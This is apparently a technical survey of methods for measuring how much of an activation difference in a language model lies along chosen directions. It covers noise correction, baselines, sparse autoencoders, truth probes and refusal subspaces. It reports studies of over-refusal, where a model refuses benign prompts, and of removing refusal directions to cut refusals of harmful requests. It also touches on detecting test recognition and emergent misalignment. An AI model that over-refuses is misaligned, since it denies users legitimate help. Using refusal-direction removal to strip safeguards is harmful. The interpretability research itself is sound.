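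*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows why the original units are arbitrary in some networks. One can multiply a hidden layer's activations by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer's weights. When Cain did this to a small digit classifier, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average.

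The argument is weaker for language models, because each block first divides the activation by its overall size, and stretching one coordinate changes that size. A rotation changes neither the size nor the projection shares. The raw units are therefore not arbitrary, but a vector that is long in these units may still be unimportant.

Other ways of measuring length replace the ordinary inner product with one weighted by a matrix M:

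share of u = (uᵀMΔ)² / [(uᵀMu)(ΔᵀMΔ)].

With M equal to the identity matrix, this is the raw share.

#### Whitened shares

Whitening uses M = Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the within-condition covariance, and extends the division by standard deviations to correlated coordinates. The squared length ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ then measures how well the best linear probe could separate the conditions, so a whitened share suits questions about detection.

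Using a probe's pattern Σw instead of its weights w simplifies the formula to

(w·Δ)² / [(wᵀΣw)(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)],

the probe's squared signal-to-noise ratio divided by the highest one possible. Fisher's discriminant always has a whitened share of 100%, even where its weights have a raw share of 5%. In Haufe and colleagues' two-coordinate example, a probe that reads only the first coordinate has a whitened share of 41%.

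Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, point out that comparing two sets of probe weights requires the covariance, whereas comparing activation differences requires its inverse. They used a covariance-weighted cosine to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every setting they tried, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. This result supports covariance weighting for questions about detection, but it isn't evidence about which directions steer a model.

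Whitening also requires a good estimate of Σ. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates it from 600 activations of a 3B model and adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry before inverting. A covariance matrix estimated from 600 activations has nonzero variance in at most 599 directions. In every other direction, the added constant alone makes the inverse 1,000, so those directions can dominate the result. Anyone who reports a whitened share should repeat the calculation with several values of the constant.

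#### Output-based shares

One can also measure a change in activation by how much it alters the model's predictions. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a matrix for measuring this, G = JᵀHJ. J describes how a small change at the chosen layer alters the final layer's activation, and H describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to changes in that final activation. For a small change Δ, ½ΔᵀGΔ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after adding Δ.

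This way of measuring length differs greatly from the raw one. Wang and colleagues found that G has an effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, of 2–17% of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions, although their approximation for these models kept only 50 directions. Replacing G with the identity matrix in their steering method increased unwanted changes in the model's predictions by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen. In the deepest layers they tested in Llama and Qwen, the advantage of G was no longer significant.

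The inner product of Park and co-workers is related to G but takes less compute. Nguyen and Leng (2025) explain in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis* that it uses the covariance of the output layer's token vectors. Under this inner product, the squared length of an activation difference Δ is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the changes in token scores when Δ is added to the last layer. This covariance is the same for every prompt, but its connection to the model's output holds only at the last layer.

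In the invented model where only the second coordinate affects refusals, an output-based inner product raises the test direction's share from 1% to 100%. In real models, this inner product can't replace an intervention, because G changes from prompt to prompt, holds only for small changes, and covers only the next token, while a refusal may depend on many tokens. G also counts every change in the prediction, including changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

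The raw share is the easiest to reproduce and is a reasonable default. If the whitened share is very different, the researcher should report both, because in that case the claim that a direction explains most of Δ holds only in one set of units.

### Coordinates with very large activations

Raw shares can fail badly when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that a handful of coordinates were 10 to 100 times the median in every model it examined.

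In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) calculated the average difference vector between negated and positive sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. In both Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, one such coordinate held 84–93% of the squared length of each vector. The average cosine between languages was 0.96 in both models. When they set that coordinate to zero, the average fell to 0.64 in the 4B model and 0.67 in the 12B model. Judging by the squares of these cosines, one language's direction seems to explain over 90% of another's difference with the coordinate included, and only 41–45% without it.

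The coordinate contributed almost nothing to steering. Removing it from the steering vectors and rescaling them to their original length changed how often they reversed a translation's meaning by an average of 0.4–0.5 percentage points. Sadeghi and Becker also studied Gemma-3-12B and report that a component of its Δ neither detects a concept nor steers the model, so this coordinate may be that component.

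The correction can also raise the similarity or leave it almost unchanged. In Gemma-3-1B, one coordinate accounted for between 0.2% and 53% of the squared length, depending on the language, and removing it raised the average cosine from 0.54 to 0.64. In the Qwen and Llama models, the largest coordinate never accounted for more than 4%, so removing it made almost no difference.

The simplest safeguard is to list the largest entries of Δ and calculate the share with and without them. These coordinates still matter to the model. They largely determine the activation's size, which each block divides by, so changing one inside the model rescales all the others. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues removed the coordinate from the vector they added but left it in the model's own activations.

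### Correcting for sampling noise

An average over a limited number of prompts contains errors in every coordinate. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these errors can add more to the squared length of Δ than the real difference does.

Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions with a within-condition variance of 1 in each, and a researcher averages 100 examples per condition. Each coordinate of a mean then has an error variance of 1/100, and each coordinate of the difference Δ has an error variance of 2/100. Across all coordinates, this adds about 82 to the squared length of Δ. If the true squared length is 25, the measured one averages 107. The squared length along a fixed direction u rises only from 9 to 9.02 on average, so a true share of 36% appears as about 8%. Reducing the added error to 5% of the true squared length would take more than 6,500 examples per condition.

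Noise can also raise a share. As noise grows, the measured share approaches the fraction of within-condition variance that lies in the subspace, whatever the true Δ is. That fraction can be large even for a small subspace. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two directions could hold 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. If the subspace in the example above held 60% of the same total variance, noise would add 49 to the numerator and 82 to the denominator, and a true share of 36% would be measured as 54%.

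#### Splitting the data

One can remove most of this bias by calculating the difference twice, on separate sets of examples A and B, and multiplying across the two:

corrected share = (Δ_A · PΔ_B) / (Δ_A · Δ_B).

The errors in Δ_A and Δ_B are independent, so their products average to zero. The numerator therefore averages ‖PΔ‖², and the denominator averages ‖Δ‖². With 50 examples per condition in each half, the corrected share in the example is about 36%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

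A single split wastes information, because it never multiplies two examples from the same half. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses the same approach for repeated recordings of neural responses, and averages over all pairs of different recordings to reduce the noise without bringing back the bias. For n matched prompt pairs, the equivalent estimate of ‖PΔ‖² is

(n²‖PΔ̄‖² − Σᵢ‖PΔᵢ‖²) / [n(n − 1)],

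where Δ̄ is the average of the Δᵢ. Leaving out P gives the estimate of ‖Δ‖².

P still has to come from other data, because using Δ_A as the direction gives the circular result of 100% again. The correction also does not remove noise in the probe direction. That is fine when the question is about one particular probe, but it understates the share that a better estimate of the same direction would explain.

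The corrected share can fall below 0 or exceed 100% because it is a ratio of two noisy estimates. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) notes the same property in a similar ratio for online experiments. A denominator near zero is a more serious problem. *Measured or Real?* (2026) proves that noise-corrected correlations have infinite mean squared error when the estimated reliability in the denominator can fall just above zero, even if the numerator comes from separate data. This matters mainly for small samples and weak signals. If Δ_A · Δ_B isn't clearly above zero, the data don't establish a reproducible difference, so there is no point in calculating a share of it.

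#### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval shows how much the share would vary with a different sample of prompts. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the existing pairs, with replacement, recalculates the share, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If several prompts come from the same template, the researcher has to draw the whole group together.

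Resampling has to be done separately within A and B, because otherwise copies of one example can end up in both halves and their errors no longer cancel. It also shouldn't be applied to the uncorrected share, because each new sample adds more noise. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the resampled differences would have an average squared length of about 188, and the interval would centre near 5%, below even the biased 8%.

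### Null baselines

Whether a share of 5% is large depends on how much an irrelevant direction would contain. The simplest baseline is a random k-dimensional subspace. The shares of Δ's squared length along d perpendicular axes sum to 1, and a random subspace is equally likely to point any way, so its average share is exactly k/d. For one direction in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.024%.

This null baseline is far too low because activations don't spread evenly over all their dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. If Δ lies in a 100-dimensional subspace, a random direction in that subspace has an average share of 1%, about 80 times the 1/d baseline, even though it is unrelated to the concept.

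Punglia and colleagues looked for ten-dimensional language subspaces in four models, using maths problems in eleven languages, and measured the subspaces' shares on a different set of problems. One method built the subspace from the average activation for each language. At the layer where it did worst, its share was 24.0% in R1-Distill-7B and 32.8% in GLM-Z1-9B. A random ten-dimensional subspace would average about 0.3%. But the ten directions of greatest variance, which they found without language labels, had shares of 26.5% and 34.6%.

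The other method finds directions in which translations of the same problem repeatedly differ, and it beat the high-variance directions in all four models. But a new probe could still identify the language with more than 99.7% accuracy after either language subspace was completely removed. A subspace can therefore hold a substantial share of a difference without containing all the information about it.

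#### Directions drawn from the activation covariance

A fairer null baseline uses random directions drawn according to the covariance of the activations, Σ. Each direction is Σ^½z scaled to length one, where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Like a typical learned direction, these directions mostly lie where activations vary a lot. Σ should be the within-condition covariance, because the pooled covariance includes the gap between the conditions and would put some of Δ into the baseline.

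A similar problem arises when deleting subspaces from activations, because deleting any high-variance subspace might harm a model. *DecodeShare* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares its chosen subspace with controls matched in dimension and in the average squared length removed. The same matching would work for projection shares.

#### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels tests the whole procedure for finding a direction. With matched pairs, the researcher swaps the labels within randomly chosen pairs, which flips the sign of their Δᵢ, and then fits a new direction in the same way as the original, including any choice of layer or regularisation. The researcher then computes the real Δ on separate data and measures the share of it that lies along the new direction. Repeating this process gives a null distribution for the share.

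The shuffle applies to the labels of the fitting data. Shuffling the labels of the data used to measure Δ would remove the difference and leave a denominator close to zero.

In the earlier example of 16 pairs, the mean squared distance of the individual differences from the true mean is 16 times the true mean's squared length. A direction fitted with the correct labels captures about 50% of the true Δ on average. With shuffled labels, the average is about 5%, because the flipped signs rarely balance exactly and some of the true difference remains. A researcher who used 1/d as the baseline would have mistaken that 5% for a real finding.

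Beating this baseline shows that the labels matter, but not that the direction represents the intended concept. A direction that represents only format would also beat it whenever format is correlated with testing, so the comparison with a format direction is still necessary.

### Several directions at once

The shares of individual directions add up to their joint share only when the directions are perpendicular. With Δ = (3, 4, 0), the direction (1, 0, 0) has a share of 36% and (0.8, 0.6, 0) has a share of 92%, for a total of 128%. The two directions span the plane that contains Δ, so their joint share is 100%.

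The total can also be far too low. If Δ = (0, 1), the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) each explain about 1% of Δ, but together they explain all of it.

The solution is to use one projector for the whole set. If the columns of V are the directions, then

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

When some directions are nearly parallel, VᵀV is nearly singular, and small errors in the directions can change P a lot. Dropping near-duplicate directions avoids this, but no projector can separate concepts whose directions coincide. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that different features can in principle add almost identical directions to an activation and still have probes that tell them apart. In that case, we can't tell from a high share which of the features changed.

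Adding a direction never lowers the joint share, so researchers should also report how much each direction contributes. In the three-dimensional example, adding (0.8, 0.6, 0) after (1, 0, 0) raises the share by 64 percentage points, but adding (1, 0, 0) after (0.8, 0.6, 0) raises it by only 8. Researchers should therefore fix the order in advance. It also helps to list each direction's share on its own and how much the joint share drops when that direction is left out of the full set.

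At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, Punglia and colleagues' translation-based method reached a share of 47.9% with ten directions and 74.0% with 100. The first ten directions added an average of 4.8 points each, and the next 90 added only 0.3 each. Reporting only the 74% would hide how spread out the rest of the difference is. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found a similar decline in a related measure, the part of a model's output gradients that lies in a probe's subspace. The leading probe directions differed most from random ones, so averaging over more directions made the subspace look weaker.

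### Splitting a difference into sparse autoencoder features

A researcher with no list of candidate directions can take them from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients f(h), and its decoder uses them to calculate the reconstruction ĥ:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec.

The function σ makes most coefficients zero and the rest positive. Each coefficient belongs to one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's decoder vector.

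Decoder vectors usually aren't perpendicular, so a subspace of several features needs the joint projector. The number of features also has to stay small, because a large dictionary can span the whole space and give a share of 100% for any Δ. The autoencoder that Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues used for Gemma-3-4B, for example, has about 16,000 features in a space of 2,560 dimensions. Searching the dictionary for the best feature raises the baseline too. The best of 16,000 random directions in that space would have a share of about 0.7%, roughly 17 times the average for one random direction.

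#### Why encoding the difference directly fails

Feeding Δ into the encoder and reading off the features gives misleading results, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*. They averaged the differences over 340 prompt pairs about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They then encoded this average and a vector of zeros.

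The results were almost the same. The strongest feature had a coefficient of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zero vector. An autoencoder learns from whole activations, which are much longer than the difference between two of them. When the input is as short as Δ, the constant b_enc largely determines the output.

Scaling up Δ doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations contain components that are present for almost any prompt, and b_enc compensates for them. Subtracting one activation from another cancels those components, and scaling the difference can't restore them.

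The encoder can't produce negative coefficients, which causes a separate error. A feature that is weaker in the first condition should have a negative coefficient in Δ. Of the features active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were stronger on the side without the behaviour, so the encoder can't represent their decrease. It can also give a positive coefficient to the wrong feature. For example, one feature active mainly on the negative prompts had a cosine of −0.82 with another that was rarely active on either side. A decrease along the first looks like an increase along the second, so the second appeared in the decomposition.

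#### Encoding both conditions first

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding each activation separately and subtracting the coefficients afterwards. Let δⱼ be the change in feature j's average coefficient and dⱼ its decoder vector. The constant b_dec cancels, which leaves

Δ = Σⱼ δⱼdⱼ + e,

where e is the difference between the average reconstruction errors in the two conditions. The encoder now receives only ordinary activations, and δⱼ can be negative.

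If we take the inner product of both sides with Δ and divide by ‖Δ‖², each feature contributes δⱼ(dⱼ·Δ)/‖Δ‖². Unlike projection shares, these contributions add up to 100% with the error term included, though some can be negative. The two measures can also give different values for the same feature. For example, if Δ = (3, 4, 0) comes entirely from a feature with decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), then a feature along (1, 0, 0) whose coefficient didn't change contributes 0% but has a projection share of 36%.

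The error term can be large. If an autoencoder fails to reconstruct 10% of the squared length of an activation of length 100, the error has a length of about 32, about three times the length of a Δ of length 10. Averaging over prompts removes the part of the error that varies from prompt to prompt, but any error that differs systematically between the conditions stays in e, so ‖e‖²/‖Δ‖² is worth reporting alongside the list of features.

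Later work has adapted this idea. A baseline method in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracts average coefficients and keeps the largest positive and negative changes. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues ranked features by the same kind of change but kept only those that were stronger for negated sentences. In each of three models, one such feature was enough to add or remove negation in translations from several languages. This kind of selection can work well for steering but still give an incomplete account of Δ, because it leaves out every feature that became weaker.

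Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained an autoencoder on differences between activations. They matched each activation from one condition with its nearest neighbour from the other and subtracted the two. Their autoencoder has few features and no constant term in the decoder, so it rebuilds each difference using only decoder vectors. Because it is trained on differences, it avoids the mismatch that Mayne and colleagues found. Its coefficients still can't be negative, so a change in the opposite direction needs its own feature.

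Applying this to a vector separating unsafe from safe answers revealed components related to refusing requests. Removing them changed the vector's effect on the model, so the original vector had evidently mixed several behaviours. As with any direction fitted to Δ, the dictionary's projection share has to be measured on prompts that weren't used for fitting.

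## How much of the variation between examples lies along the direction

A projection share describes the average difference between two conditions and ignores how much individual prompts vary. A variance share includes that variation, but papers use at least three denominators for it: the total variance of all activations, the part of that variance due to the gap between the conditions, and the variation among the differences within matched pairs. The same direction can account for 1% of one denominator and 100% of another.

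### Splitting the total variance

Pool the examples from both conditions and let π be the fraction that belong to condition 1. The total variance is the average squared distance of an activation from the overall mean, μ = πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀. The mean of condition 1 differs from μ by (1 − π)Δ, and the mean of condition 0 differs from it by −πΔ. Examples also vary around the mean of their own condition. Adding this spread to the squared distances of the two means, and weighting each condition by its number of examples, gives

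total variance = π(1 − π)²‖Δ‖² + (1 − π)π²‖Δ‖² + tr Σ = π(1 − π)‖Δ‖² + tr Σ.

The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the diagonal entries of the within-condition covariance matrix Σ, which are the variances of the individual coordinates.

Suppose that ‖Δ‖² is 25, tr Σ is 500 and half the examples belong to each condition. The gap between the conditions then contributes 6.25 of the 506.25 units of total variance, or 1.2%. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 along Δ within each condition, so the two means are five standard deviations apart in that direction. If the scores in each condition are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.9998, and a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies 0.6% of examples. The other 499 units of within-condition variance are perpendicular to Δ and don't affect the score.

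For the direction u = Δ/‖Δ‖, three different percentages are all correct:

| Quantity | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance that lies along u | 7.25 / 506.25 | 1.4% |
| Variance between conditions that lies along u | 6.25 / 6.25 | 100% |
| Variance of the scores along u that is due to the condition | 6.25 / 7.25 | 86% |

With two conditions, the share of the between-condition variance that lies along the direction equals the projection share, because the factor π(1 − π) cancels. The 86% is the squared correlation between score and condition, which measures how well the direction separates the two conditions. If a paper reports it as "variance explained", readers may confuse it with the 1.4%.

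The share of total variance also depends on the mix of prompts. If only 10% of the examples were tests, the gap would contribute 2.25 units instead of 6.25, or 0.45% of the total, even though the model and Δ would not change. Researchers who compare these shares across datasets should therefore use the same mix in each.

### Measured shares for truth directions

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured these shares in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each of nine tasks, six using statements about which country a city is in and three using equations such as 37 + 15 = 52. At layer 25, they calculated the share of total variance along the probe direction and the share along the perpendicular direction with the most variance.

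| Statements to judge | Probe direction | Largest perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| One negated fact | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Count over two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Count over five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Two counts over six cities | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
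| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

The shares are a poor guide to how well each probe works. One-operation arithmetic has a share of 1.0%, and its true and false equations separate clearly. Counting over five cities has a slightly larger share, but its probe has an AUROC of only about 0.82. Counting over two cities has a share of 3.3%, and its probe has an AUROC of nearly 1.

The model does not necessarily represent truth 17 times as strongly for simple facts as for arithmetic. Sentences about one city all follow the same template, so little else varies and the total variation, which is the denominator, is small. The harder statements are also longer, which Poulis and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound. They also used the probes' weights, which tend to avoid noisy directions, so the difference of means would probably have had larger shares. Even 1.0% is about 40 times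 the average share for a random direction in this model's 4,096 dimensions.

Truth researchers have also chosen a layer by dividing the variance between conditions by the variance within them and picking the layer with the largest ratio. Poulis and colleagues found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. The ratio can also be small when the probe works well. In the invented example, it is only 6.25/500, or 0.0125, despite the near-perfect AUROC. Another layer could have a larger ratio but a worse probe, because the ratio counts within-condition variance in directions that the probe ignores.

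The direction also changed with the task and the prompt. A probe trained on counts over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. For the simplest factual tasks, asking the model whether the statement was correct made the new probe directions almost perpendicular to the old ones. A variance share measured for one task and prompt wording may therefore not hold for another.

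### A truth direction that reverses under negation

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with a two-dimensional truth subspace. Let t_A be the average activation for true affirmative statements minus the average for false ones, and let t_N be the same difference for negated statements. If these vectors point in different directions, two other vectors describe them more conveniently:

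general direction: t_G ∝ t_A + t_N

polarity-dependent direction: t_P ∝ t_A − t_N.

The difference between true and false statements has the same sign along t_G for affirmative and negated statements, but it reverses along t_P when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of t_G and t_P, and the t_P part then pushes its score the wrong way on negated statements.

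*Truth is Universal* reports this structure in models from the Gemma, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 families. A classifier based on that structure detected lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance at each layer lay along the general direction and how much lay along the polarity-dependent direction. The total excludes variation unrelated to truth. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 0.38 of this variance and the general direction for about 0.09. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-dependent direction, whose share was declining.

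Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, such a probe worked on both kinds of statement.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions. This weakens the claim that truth has two dimensions, but not the claim that there is a general truth direction, which gets stronger after layer 12. The transition may also happen at different depths in different models, since the polarity-dependent direction was still stronger about halfway through a small Qwen model, as described below.

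Even if a large share of the variation lay along t_G, that wouldn't prove that the model uses t_G as a single feature. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepted that t_G could be a combination of several features that happen to coincide on the statements tested. The direction's success on new topics and statement types makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Variation among matched pairs

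With matched pairs, one can also ask how much the individual differences Δᵢ vary around their average. Write Δᵢ = Δ̄ + eᵢ, where Δ̄ is the average difference and the deviations eᵢ average to zero. Then

‖Δᵢ‖² = ‖Δ̄‖² + 2Δ̄·eᵢ + ‖eᵢ‖².

Averaging over the pairs removes the middle term and leaves

mean ‖Δᵢ‖² = ‖Δ̄‖² + tr Cov(Δᵢ).

The last term is the variance of the pair differences, summed over all coordinates. It depends on how the prompts are paired, although Δ̄ does not. In the earlier example, pairing prompts at random would make this term 2 × 500 = 1,000, so the average difference would account for 25/1,025 of the mean squared length, or 2.4%. If the two prompts in each pair share 90% of their within-condition variation, because they have the same topic and style, the term falls to 100 and the average difference accounts for 25/125, or 20%.

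Even with this good matching, four fifths of the squared length of a typical Δᵢ is unrelated to the average, so the direction is a poor description of what changed in any one pair. It still orders almost every pair correctly, because the component of Δᵢ along it averages 5 with a standard deviation of less than 1.

A minority of pairs can also produce the average difference. Suppose a model recognises one test in five, and its activation moves by 10 along u in those pairs and doesn't move in the others. The average difference is 2 along u, so u has a projection share of 100%, although nothing changes in 80% of the pairs. The mean squared length of the differences is 20, and the average accounts for 4 of that, or 20%. This is the same percentage as in the previous example, where nearly every pair moved. A histogram of the components u·Δᵢ would distinguish the two cases.

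#### Agreement between pairs and steering

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether variation among pairs predicts how well their average works for steering. The thesis covers 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, such as whether it would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. For each set, Braun filled in both possible answers to 250 questions, recorded Llama 2-7B-Chat's activations at layer 13, and averaged the differences between the two answers' activations to get a steering vector.

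Braun measures directional agreement as the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. If all the differences have the same length, the square of this average equals ‖Δ̄‖² divided by mean ‖Δᵢ‖², the fraction calculated above. To measure the effect of steering, Braun recorded how far the vector shifted the model's preference between the two answers on 500 new questions, and how often it shifted the preference the wrong way.

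Datasets were easier to steer when they had higher agreement or when their two sets of activations were better separated along the difference of means. Steering also failed on fewer questions in datasets with higher agreement. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Low agreement is a useful warning sign, but the evidence is a correlation in one model. Another plausible explanation is that the model barely represents the behaviour at the chosen layer, so Δ̄ is short compared with the noise in each pair. Agreement will then be low and steering weak even if the behaviour has a single direction. The recorded token can also lower agreement, because it is the answer letter, A in one prompt and B in the other. If the letter that matches the behaviour varies between questions, the letter's contribution tends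 to cancel in the average but stays in every Δᵢ, which lowers agreement for a reason unrelated to the behaviour.

Agreement also has a nonzero baseline, because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. For 250 random differences of similar length, the average cosine would be about 1/√250, or 0.06. Leaving each pair out of the average it is compared with removes this bias.

#### The direction of greatest variation

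A singular value decomposition finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the pair differences' total squared length, without averaging them. It also ranks the remaining perpendicular directions by their share. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applied this method to pairs of true and false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Swapping the labels within a pair only changes the sign of Δᵢ, so the squared length along any fixed direction stays the same. As Vicidomini proves, the decomposition therefore gives the same directions whichever statement in each pair is called true. The labels affect only how the total divides between the average difference and the variation around it. Shuffling labels within pairs is a good null baseline for a share of the average difference, but it can't test a share of mean ‖Δᵢ‖², because the shuffled result always equals the real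 one.

When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, the leading direction had a cosine of 0.96 with the polarity-dependent truth direction, t_P, and 0.16 with the general one. The angle between t_A and t_N, whose cosine was −0.415 at the neighbouring layer, explains this. If the two vectors have equal length, their average has a squared length of (1 − 0.415)/2, or 29% of theirs. The other 71% lies along t_P, so a method that ranks directions by squared length puts t_P first.

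The direction that accounts for most of the variation among the pairs changes sign when a statement is negated, so ranking directions by squared length would be a bad way to choose a truth probe here. The general direction classified negated statements with an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.079 for an axis fitted to affirmative statements.

Squaring the lengths also gives long differences more weight, so a few unusual pairs could determine the leading direction. Vicidomini checked this in four models by scaling every difference to length one. The new leading directions had cosines of at least 0.966 with the original ones, so unequal lengths had little effect in these models.

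### Counting effective dimensions

A single direction can describe a set of activations or differences well only if most of their variation is concentrated there. Principal component analysis (PCA) measures this by finding perpendicular directions in order of variance. If the variances are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, three common ways to summarise them are:

- components to reach 80%: the smallest k for which λ₁ + … + λ_k is at least 80% of the total;
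- participation ratio: (Σλ)² / Σλ²;
- stable rank: Σλ / λ₁, the total divided by the largest variance.

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio and stable rank both equal k. Otherwise the measures can differ widely. Suppose one direction has a variance of 50 and fifty others have a variance of 1 each. It takes 31 components to reach 80% of the variance, but the participation ratio is 3.9 and the stable rank is 2. For ten directions with a variance of 10 each, the values are 8, 10 and 10. The first set of activations has more dimensions than the second by the 80% rule, but fewer by the other two measures.

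The 80% rule is sensitive to many small components, including noise, while the stable rank depends only on the largest component's share of the total. All three measures also depend on sample size, which limits how many components PCA can find.

#### Over-refusal

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses such counts to compare over-refusal in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with harmful-refusal, the paper's term for declining a harmful request. One of its over-refusal prompts asks the model to translate a question about making chlorine gas.

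Activations for over-refusals needed more principal components to reach 80% of their variance than those for harmful-refusals. Maskey and colleagues take this as evidence that no small set of directions captures over-refusal. The count is weak support for that claim, because PCA on refused prompts alone includes variance from differences between tasks and topics as well as any differences in how the model refuses. At layer 12, activations clustered mainly by task, and over-refusals lay inside the cluster for their own task.

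A better test in the same study calculates a separate refusal direction for each task, then measures how much of that set a single best-fitting direction captures. In LLaMA, it captured 79.7% for harmful-refusal and 46.9% for over-refusal. If these are shares of squared length, the stable ranks are 1.3 and 2.1. Averaging over the prompts within each task removes much of their variation in topic, so this comparison more directly tests whether refusal has a single direction.

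However, the gap nearly disappears in the other two models. The shares were 78.9% and 74.6% in Qwen2.5-7B, and 73.5% and 67.3% in Gemma-3-4B. Maskey and colleagues therefore describe the over-refusal result as established only in LLaMA.

Sampling noise may account for part of the gap even there. The extended dataset contains 59 harmful-refusals but only 12 over-refusals for message drafting, and some other tasks are similarly uneven. Directions averaged over fewer examples are noisier and so agree less with one another. The shift from an answered prompt to an over-refused one is also short, so the noise is larger relative to it.

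Interventions give the claim some independent support. Removing the general harmful-refusal direction cut harmful-refusals from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. Adjusting the steering to the task eliminated over-refusals and left harmful-refusals at 30%. Task-specific directions evidently help, but removing the general direction also prevented more than half of the over-refusals, so the two kinds of refusal must have much in common.

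#### When a better probe doesn't mean more dimensions

Some researchers infer the number of dimensions from how much worse a simple direction performs than the best probe. Vicidomini compared the leading direction of the pair differences with a logistic-regression probe. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989, while on a mixture of two larger, more varied datasets, the direction had 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Vicidomini reads the larger gap as a sign that truth occupies more dimensions when the material is varied or unfamiliar to the model.

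But a logistic-regression probe also scores examples along a single direction, and it can do better just by cancelling noise, as the best probes did in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. A more direct test would be to remove the probe direction and check whether a new probe still works, or to compare directions fitted separately to each type of fact.

The gap also depends on which token's activation the researcher uses. Vicidomini ended each statement with a full stop and used the activation there, so both statements in a pair ended in the same token. Without the full stop, the last token was part of the answer, and the average gap over six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini attributes this drop, which made truth look almost one-dimensional, to the identity of the answer word.

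*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) counts dimensions among probe directions instead of activations. It trains one probe to recognise true statements and another to recognise false ones. The effective rank of the two directions, another measure of how evenly a set spreads over its dimensions, was 1.73 for one type of probe and 1.93 for another. It would be close to 1 if the directions were exact opposites. Truth and falsehood may therefore be partly separate concepts in these models, but noise in the two sets of probe weights would also push the value towards 2.

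### Rebuilding new shifts from training shifts

If a few directions capture how one set of examples changes, they might also capture the changes in another set. Zhang and colleagues tested this for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice or insecure code, and recorded activations for the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. Here Δᵢ is the change in the activation for prompt i.

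Zhang and colleagues found the principal components of these shifts for the training prompts and used them to rebuild the shift x of each evaluation prompt:

x̂ = μ + P(x − μ).

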